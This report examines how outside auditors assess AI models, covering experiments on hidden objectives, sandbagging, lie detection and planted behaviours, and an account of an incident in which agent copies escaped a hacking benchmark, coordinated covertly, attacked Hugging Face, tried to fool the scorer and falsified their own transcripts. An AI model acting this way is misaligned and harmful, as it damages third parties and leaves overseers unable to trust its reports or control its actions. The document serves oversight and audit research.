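The best open models are also somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December with an index that combines many tests. For each open model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models were two to six months behind at release.

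Other measures give similar or larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers of open models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests. If so, the public scores overstate how well open models can substitute for closed ones.

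All these figures leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

For many questions, a lag of a few months matters little. Researchers who want to know how a model with a given score handles medical questions can wait for an open model to reach that score. The lag matters more for behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. If the ability to recognise tests had first appeared in Fable 5.2, for instance, researchers with only open models could not have found it.

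### Whether findings carry over

Two models with the same score can behave differently because their developers used different data and training methods. Even models trained the same way can differ. For example, the four versions of AlphaZero played the Berlin Defence at different rates.

Go provides the most detailed evidence about which findings carry over to other versions and programs. An adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the latest KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. Without further training, it seldom beat other programs, such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 2.5% of games against the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues later built. After more training against that program, it won 78%, still using the ring strategy.

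The general weakness therefore carried over to other programs much better than the exact sequence of moves. The original adversary had learned to predict KataGo's replies, so it often failed against other programs, which replied differently, but a person who understood why rings were vulnerable could adapt to each opponent.

The chess findings have extended to other networks in the Leela family. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several networks, although they tested the cause in only one. Similar results from language models suggest that late layers can override correct answers in very different systems. They don't show that language models look ahead as Leela does, and Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from their own results.

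Outsiders can test whether a behaviour found in an open model also occurs in a closed one, but they cannot check findings about activations this way. If fine-tuning an open model reveals a type of prompt that makes it give dangerous advice, they can send similar prompts to a closed model through its API. Dangerous answers would show that the closed model shares the weakness, but safe answers would not rule it out, because the closed model may need a slightly different prompt, just as the transformer program needed a slightly different ring.

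## Experiments that compare levels of access on the same task

An outsider may have to choose between asking a developer for a model's weights and asking for a larger query budget. Researchers compare how much these options would help by giving auditors different levels of access to the same model. They usually plant a flaw in the model first, so they know what the auditors should find.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

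In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a secret aim. They gave it documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers trained it to conceal this aim and asked four teams that knew nothing about the aim to investigate the model.

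*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. The successful methods included searching the training data, analysing activations with sparse autoencoders, and using prompts designed to reveal the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), access to weights and training data was enough to find the objective, but API access wasn't.

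An experiment with four teams can show that auditors are able to find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for, but it is too small to show how much the level of access mattered. If one team was going to fail anyway, through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the API.

The experiment also can't separate the value of weights from the value of training data, because the successful teams had both. Some of the training documents described the errors that the model had learned to exploit, so a team could have made a lot of progress by reading them without looking inside the model. People who download an open model rarely get its training data, so they might not have done as well. To separate the two, researchers would need several teams with the data and an API, and several with the weights alone.

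### How far queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources at once: access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power. Their auditor was a small neural network that learned from examples with known answers, and they made it larger or smaller to represent more or less computing power. They gave it three tasks:

- estimating a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups
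- detecting when a developer has falsified a classifier's response to a query
- detecting when a language model's reply is a lie

The measure for the fairness task was mean absolute error, the average size of the auditor's errors regardless of direction. If two classifiers have true gaps of 0.20 and 0.10, and the auditor estimates 0.25 and 0.07, its errors are 0.05 and 0.03, and the mean absolute error is 0.04.

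The measure for the other two tasks was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen lie than to a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Task | Gain from more queries | Gain from a larger auditing network | Gain from deeper access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
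| Fairness gap (reduction in error) | 0.04 to 0.10, if the network is fairly large | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Falsified responses (AUROC) | Little beyond about 100 queries per model | Little beyond the smallest networks | About 0.19 in total |
| Lies (AUROC) | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | 0.13 from the first hidden layer revealed, at most 0.01 from each one after |

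The fairness gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by counting predictions. For yes-or-no predictions, the standard error is at most 0.10 with 50 queries per group and at most 0.01 with 5,000. An auditor who can see the hidden layers can use somewhat fewer queries, but can learn little about the gap that enough queries wouldn't show.

Access to a model's internals may help more when auditors don't know which inputs would reveal a bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests language models for bias by changing activations linked to a concept. This often revealed substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed the risk, so the bias did affect the models' outputs, and the ordinary test had missed it by using the wrong inputs.

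### Falsified responses

In the falsification task, the developer answers a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips. An auditor who sees only the prediction does no better than guessing, however many queries they make, because either answer could be genuine. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction raises AUROC by 0.08. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output adds another 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input adds another 0.05, probably because that layer keeps details of the input that later layers lose. With all of this access, AUROC averages about 0.69 across settings, including those with very few queries.

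An auditor with the weights wouldn't need a detector, because it could run the classifier on the original query and compare the answers. Without the weights, it could send some of the same queries through an ordinary customer account, if the developer serves the same model there. The experiment therefore applies mainly to audits where the developer runs every query and nobody can repeat one independently.

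### Lies in language models

For the lie task, Goyal and colleagues used four open models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model labeled statements true or false, sometimes after an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and mislabeled a statement it otherwise labeled correctly. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

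On average, a detector trained on 100 transcripts with activations from one hidden layer scored 0.92, while one trained on 3,000 transcripts without hidden-layer activations scored 0.90. With one layer's activations and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. The useful layer was the one nearest the output, so a developer could have provided nearly all the benefit by sharing that layer's activations while keeping the weights private.

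Access helped more on some models than others. From the text alone, detectors scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator who set access rules after testing only Gemma would underestimate how much access auditors of a model like Mistral need.

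These scores are for the kind of lie the detectors were trained on. On new kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model denied knowing an answer when the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model under similar pressure gave a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On this second kind, detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

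More transcripts usually made detectors with hidden layers slightly worse on new lies. Every lie in their training data followed an instruction to lie, so the detectors may have learned to recognise a model that had been given that instruction. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who are often looking for deception that nobody has yet labelled, because an AUROC of 0.98 on known lies is a poor guide to how well a detector will do on new ones.

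### The best of 64 runs

Goyal and colleagues ran every combination of resources 64 times with different random choices. Their line plots show averages, but their contour plots, which show how one resource can replace another, use whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test set. Some of the fairness figures above come from these contour plots. A real auditor couldn't pick a run this way, because that requires knowing the right answers.

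If the 64 scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Even a standard deviation of 0.01 would then put the best score about 0.02 above the average, as much as the difference between 0.90 and 0.92. The runs aren't fully independent, since they combine eight versions of the data with eight starting points for the auditing network, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

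Reporting the run with the best test score inflates results most where scores vary most, which is probably where the auditor has few queries or little access. The contour plots may therefore make poorly equipped auditors look closer to well-equipped ones than they usually are. Choosing the best run on a separate validation set and reporting its test score would have avoided most of this bias.

The models in the fairness and falsification tasks are also tiny. Each classifier takes five inputs and has fewer than 900 parameters, while the largest auditing networks in the fairness task have 200,000 parameters at each level of access. Those networks also trained on more than 1,000 similar classifiers whose fairness gaps were already known, and nobody auditing a commercial model has a training set like that. The general explanation for the fairness result should still hold for large models, but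 the exact trade-offs between queries and access may be very different.

### Automated auditors and planted behaviours

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an experiment once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training recipes for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained every copy not to confess its behaviour. The agent audited each copy 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

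With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In these tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned the answers to the agent. When the agent had to use the same sampling methods without this help, its success rate stayed at about 35%, so the gain came from the more varied prompts.

The five tools that used activations helped with only one of the four training recipes, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with another recipe and reduced success by almost four percentage points with the other two. One of these tools, which was meant to make the model more honest by changing its activations, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time investigating them.

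How much the tools helped varied a lot between cases. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 audits using chat alone. Sparse autoencoders raised that to eight, a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped the agent discover that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but with a black-box tool it found this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

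These results partly reflect the agent's skill. Sparse autoencoders sometimes gave evidence of a planted behaviour that the agent failed to identify, so a better investigator might learn more from the same activations. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) found a similar problem when an AI auditor wrote reports. Internal evidence alone did not improve the reports' grounded quality, and the auditor often misused it. Some reports still looked plausible after the researchers had shuffled the internal evidence to make it invalid.

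### Black-box methods that a chat API may not allow

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods did best. They trained models to know a secret (a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender) and deny knowing it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret.

The best methods supplied the beginning of the model's reply, or of the user's next message, and let the model continue. With these methods, the auditor was right more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Tools that read activations also beat the baseline in those settings, but by a smaller margin. When the secret was a word and the auditor asked about it directly, nearly all the methods did badly.

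These methods count as black-box, but many need more control than a chat service offers. Cywiński and colleagues call some of them "non-standard affordances". An outsider with an ordinary chat account might therefore do much worse than the black-box results suggest. A developer could close much of that gap without revealing any weights by letting auditors write any part of the conversation.

The way researchers plant a secret can also favour one kind of access. In an earlier draft of the experiment, the white-box methods did unrealistically well at finding the secret word, because the training data contained no unrelated conversations and left unusually clear traces in the activations. The researchers retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from planted behaviours can vary with the training method, and that a tool's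 benefit may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Adding internals to the same queries

In many comparisons, the auditor with internal access also asks different questions, so it is hard to tell whether the access or the questions changed the result. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) kept the queries the same. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car after it was given ten facts about the car, using a rule that depended on only two of them. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, either alone or with one internal tool's output for those decisions, and then predicted others.

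When the models gave no explanations, an auditor with only the ten decisions predicted 75.0% of the other decisions correctly. The best tool, which used gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision, raised this to 79.7%. A simpler gradient method gave 77.9%, and the other internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, stayed within about two percentage points of the 75.0% baseline.

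The best tool added about ten points when there were only three decisions to learn from. With more queries, and therefore more decisions, every method improved and the gap narrowed, though the best tool stayed ahead. This is direct evidence that more queries can make up for part of what access to internals adds when predicting behaviour.

Internal access helped the auditor more with finding the reason for a decision than with predicting it. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the auditor identified the facts in the hidden rule using F1, which penalises both missed and wrong facts. The best tool raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predictions improved much less because the auditor often knew which facts mattered but couldn't work out the exact thresholds.

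Asking the model for its reasons sometimes worked better than any internal tool. Auditors who asked predicted 81.8% of decisions correctly when the researchers had trained the model to explain itself truthfully. They predicted 73.1% when it had been trained to give false reasons, which was worse than ignoring the explanations. Auditors usually don't know which kind of model they have, so they have reason to check its explanations against further queries.

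Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

The gain is the improvement in the best possible predictions. I is the information, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), that the tool gives about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor can already learn from the queries, the explanation and the new input. If the tool adds no such information, I is zero and the tool can't improve the predictions. If I is 0.005 nats, the gain is at most five percentage points.

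### When queries are enough

Queries can reveal almost everything about small prediction programs. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes simulated tests in which GPT-6 Astra audited neural networks with up to 38,401 weights that predicted deaths among patients with bleeding around the brain. With a tool for running calculations, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, whether it could see the weights or only the predictions.

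They also trained one network on records that left out deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. On an unbiased network, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none without. Astra needed the weights to repair the biased network, but repair was its weakest task.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, repeated the test with models trained on data from real stroke patients. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using queries alone. Its simplified descriptions of two unaltered neural networks explained 94.7% of the variation in their predictions, and access to the weights raised that only to 95.1%.

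Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the checkable reports failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. The auditor could find and remove such mistakes with further queries, without needing the weights.

These networks had between 11 and 25 inputs, mostly simple patient details, and always gave the same answer to the same input. An auditor can vary each detail and record how the answer changes. Nobody can do this for all possible conversations with a language model, so the success of queries on these networks is weak evidence that querying a language model would reveal a rare behaviour.

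### Permission to fine-tune

Fine-tuning can help when a model might be hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested auditors on five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately scored below their ability on some tests.

In the first phase, the auditors could prompt the models and read their activations. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly. They then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, and ended with two correct. They caught a sandbagging model they had missed and cleared an honest one, but were no longer confident about the other sandbagging model, which they had correctly suspected earlier.

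Two out of five is no better than guessing, and one team auditing five models is too small a sample for a reliable success rate. The auditors also had more time in the second phase and already knew the models, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the improvement. On the other hand, they ran out of time to try fine-tuning on one model.

Fine-tuning was much better at revealing what the models could do. Training on one correct example from a test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability can measure it after fine-tuning without working out why the earlier score was low.

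Activations were also somewhat useful in the first phase. Simple probes gave better indications than reading the models' answers, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Some of their warnings were false, and the auditors had no easy way to tell which.

### Comparison models

None of these experiments measures the value of training data separately from that of weights. The closest evidence comes from *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), which audited 108 language models after adding harmful examples to the fine-tuning data for one task, such as writing short verse. The auditor had to work out which of 141 possible tasks was affected.

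The auditor could compare each model with the version from before fine-tuning. It ranked the right task in its top three for 73 of the 108 models when it compared token probabilities, but for only 25 or 29 when it compared activations, depending on which activations it used. The token-probability method used more prompts, but this explained little of the gap. The auditor still succeeded with token probabilities for 66 models when it used the same smaller set of prompts for both methods.

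Access to the right comparison models helped the auditor more here than access to activations alone. When it could also compare activations with those of models fine-tuned on clean data, it ranked the right task in its top three for all 108. A developer often has such models because it trains many versions, but outsiders rarely do.

Sun and colleagues tested three pairs of models that had trained on the same task, one with harmful examples and the other with clean ones. The best internal method ranked that task first for both models in every pair. This identified what the models had learned during fine-tuning, but didn't show whether the training data contained anything harmful. An auditor would have to check the model's answers or the data to find that out.

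### Which questions benefit from internals

Outsiders who want to find out whether a model can do something benefit most from permission to fine-tune it, especially if the model might be hiding an ability. Those who want to measure how often it does something should ask for more queries. The fairness experiment supports this, and so does simple statistics, as long as the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If the developer runs every query, outsiders should use some of the budget to check that the reported answers are genuine.

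The evidence is more mixed for the worst failures. Asking varied questions usually worked better than using internal tools on planted behaviours, so auditors with limited resources would probably do best to start with more and better prompts. But most of these behaviours appeared fairly often or in recognisable situations. No experiment had two auditors with equal computing power search for a rare failure when only one could use gradients. Casper and colleagues expect white-box access to help most in this kind of search.

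Internal access is most useful for learning how a model reaches its answers. In the experiment with identical queries, the best tool greatly improved the auditor's knowledge of which facts mattered but improved predictions by only a few percentage points. The lie detectors also improved a lot with access to one hidden layer, but only on familiar lies. An outsider who wants to explain a behaviour should therefore ask for activations and gradients, while one who only needs to predict it may do nearly as well with more queries.

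More queries or access to the weights probably won't be enough to show what in training caused a behaviour. Auditors need the training data, or models trained with and without the suspected part of it. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment had both the data and the weights. Repeating the experiment with some teams given only the data and others only the weights would be the most useful test of how much the data adds.

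## Records supplied for an outside investigation: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. During the test, hundreds of copies of the models, running as agents, broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they set up a message board and used it to organise the attack. The company didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

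Hugging Face could study its own servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that incident reports mostly rely on public data, which leaves out records like these. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings along with the terms of the arrangement.

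### Seven questions and a fixed period

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use about $400,000 worth of its models for free. They agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them not intended for release?
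2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did copies of the models collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. The other six resemble questions in an earlier METR proposal for such investigations. The agreement left out three others from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem.

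OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account support the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigators' scope. Nearly all their records came from 7 July or later. The period left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's systems that continued until 19 July.

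### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, Wijk and colleagues started with 150,000 entries from the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most entries were fragments of files, and when pieced together, the entries came to over 70,000 messages and files.

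OpenAI had found these first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the attack. A set chosen this way is useful for following the attack, but it can't show what share of the agents joined in and may miss activity nobody thought to search for. In their first draft, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August, they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to check that they had seen everything relevant. They offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling the data would have taken much longer.

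During the second visit, the investigators measured how much of the activity was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

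For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler selection rule. It supplied the 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced another 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. With only one message unexplained, they could be 95% confident that agents outside their set had written less than about 5% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

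The larger set changed some of the investigators' conclusions. After the second visit, they had still been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They had also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one that organised much of the others' work. While active, this agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

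They also discovered on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A new search found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set.

Other findings still depend on the smaller sets. For example, the investigators found no agent that thought OpenAI had intended it to hack Hugging Face, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts. Even if they had found none in a random sample of 30, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, and they took their sample from transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

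### Checking records that agents could alter

In most audits, the main worry is that the company has edited or withheld records, but here the agents could also have altered them. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had enough control of its systems that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and all the falsified passages they found were small, obvious tests. More skilful falsification would be harder to notice, but the investigators argue that they would probably have seen intermediate attempts first. This seems reasonable because the agents shared so much of their work on the board.

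OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, but the investigators had no direct access to its systems to confirm this. The tracing test gave them a partial check, because if OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of many agents that used the board, more of the random messages would have had no identifiable author. The test couldn't reveal an agent missing from both the board and the transcripts, or a passage cut from the middle of a transcript.

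The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators needed to work out the order of events. They estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. As a further check, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The order of events is therefore fairly reliable, but less so near the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

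### AI readers and a locked model

The three investigators couldn't read all of this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and checked selected passages themselves. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was also hard to check.

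One AI reader missed a large amount of data while preparing an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an AI reader's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, and a second AI reader then suggested that the first had been too harsh.

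False alarms were easy to correct. When the AI readers reported ten examples of agents considering whether to alert a human, the investigators checked all ten and judged only three to six to be genuine. They had no comparable way to find examples that the AI readers had missed.

Sol had also taken part in the incident, running about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis but say they can't rule out that it did. An open-weight model from another developer could have checked that analysis by reading a random sample of the same transcripts. It could have run on OpenAI's computers, so no transcripts would have left the company.

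The other 95% or so of the agents used an unreleased model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing the model. The lack of access mattered most for the question about the benchmark. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

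OpenAI's figures also support this. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. But someone would have to run the model again on a version of the benchmark without impossible tasks to find out whether the agents would then have behaved properly.

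### Thirty excerpts and a redaction statement

The version of the report that the investigators gave OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. Readers can't check whether a paraphrase makes an agent sound more deliberate or more hesitant than the original does. The investigators left out at least one passage because it wasn't among the thirty and they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

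The agreement let the investigators describe its scope and terms in general language, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. A statement at the top of the report says that, apart from the cuts it mentions, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

This statement means that, in the investigators' judgement, OpenAI didn't secretly remove a fact that would have changed their answers. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention the cut, they would have said so in the statement. But the cuts the report does mention may be important, and one of them concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The statement also covers only information that matters to the investigators' conclusions, so OpenAI could have removed details that would help someone studying a different question. It also can't cover records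 the investigators never saw.

OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the report's evidence is a better guide than its tone to how alarmed they were.

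### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the same day, 26 August. It covers a longer period than the investigators' 91-page report, and in it OpenAI admits to failures that the investigators had no permission to examine. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings.

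Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's technical report contains no code, no copy of the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents, and none of the example agthe agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's earlier report had included code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does quote some of the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues only summarize the prompt, saying that it told each agent to use one particular weakness in its target and warned that other methods would fail.

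Both reports depend on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI drew on the investigators' work, so agreement between the reports isn't independent confirmation. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it wasn't part of their task.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They had AI readers classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's post also describes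 the agents' concern about the scorer, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. But someone who read only OpenAI's account could easily conclude that the agents were just stealing answers.

### The dispute over the terms

Critics thought OpenAI had too much control over an investigation of its own failure, and some concluded that nobody should call the report independent. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, which ended before agents gained administrator control of one of its computing clusters. The investigators couldn't examine how the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a pattern, and they had so little time that they had to rely on a model involved in the incident. OpenAI could also cut text from their report and will decide whether to invite them next time. Later, longer placements inside AI companies share this problem.

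The investigators emphasise how much OpenAI widened their access. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, and it supplied far more transcripts than they had at the start. It raised their usage limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turned off filters that had blocked their analysis of hacking material. Its researchers made time for questions while the company was still working out what had happened. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

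The critics are right that the scope was too narrow for an incident this serious. But within that scope, the investigators ended up with nearly complete records and a way to test how complete they were, which outsiders rarely have. They got these only because OpenAI kept agreeing to their requests. In early August, OpenAI had decided not to assemble more data. If it had kept to that decision, the published report would have relied on transcripts covering less than a third of the activity in the attack.

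### METR's plan for root-cause investigations

METR proposes that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. Independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review those investigations in depth. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, including made-up results and attempts to cover up what agents had done.

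| METR's proposal | Hugging Face investigation |
| --- | --- |
| Run all the models involved | Not possible for the main model |
| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete for 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data, if possible | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI, with publication four weeks after the agreement |

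METR also said that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. A full investigation would examine whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

OpenAI says that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. It believes the unauthorised message boards grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

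With the access METR proposes, outsiders could count these cases in the training records. They could also compare two versions of a smaller model, one trained with the cooperative tasks and one without, to see whether both tried to contact other agents. Until someone does this, the evidence for OpenAI's explanation is mostly the company's graphs and its description of what its monitoring tools detected.

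## Evaluators placed inside the company

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt arrived at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face was over and had six days there. Evaluators who work inside a company for months could look for such behaviour while a model is still in training. Several groups asked for this in 2026, and by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to some version of it.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

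Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual.

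Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise a test. Records of a model's ordinary work for employees are useful here because nobody set up those conversations as tests.

Apollo says that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That is true, but a company could solve part of this problem by giving outsiders early checkpoints through an API. The argument for working inside is stronger when it comes to procedures. OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs weeks before the attack, and no test of the model would have revealed that they hadn't acted on them. (Apollo also wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the argument.)

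### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a more limited version of this in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May as a result.

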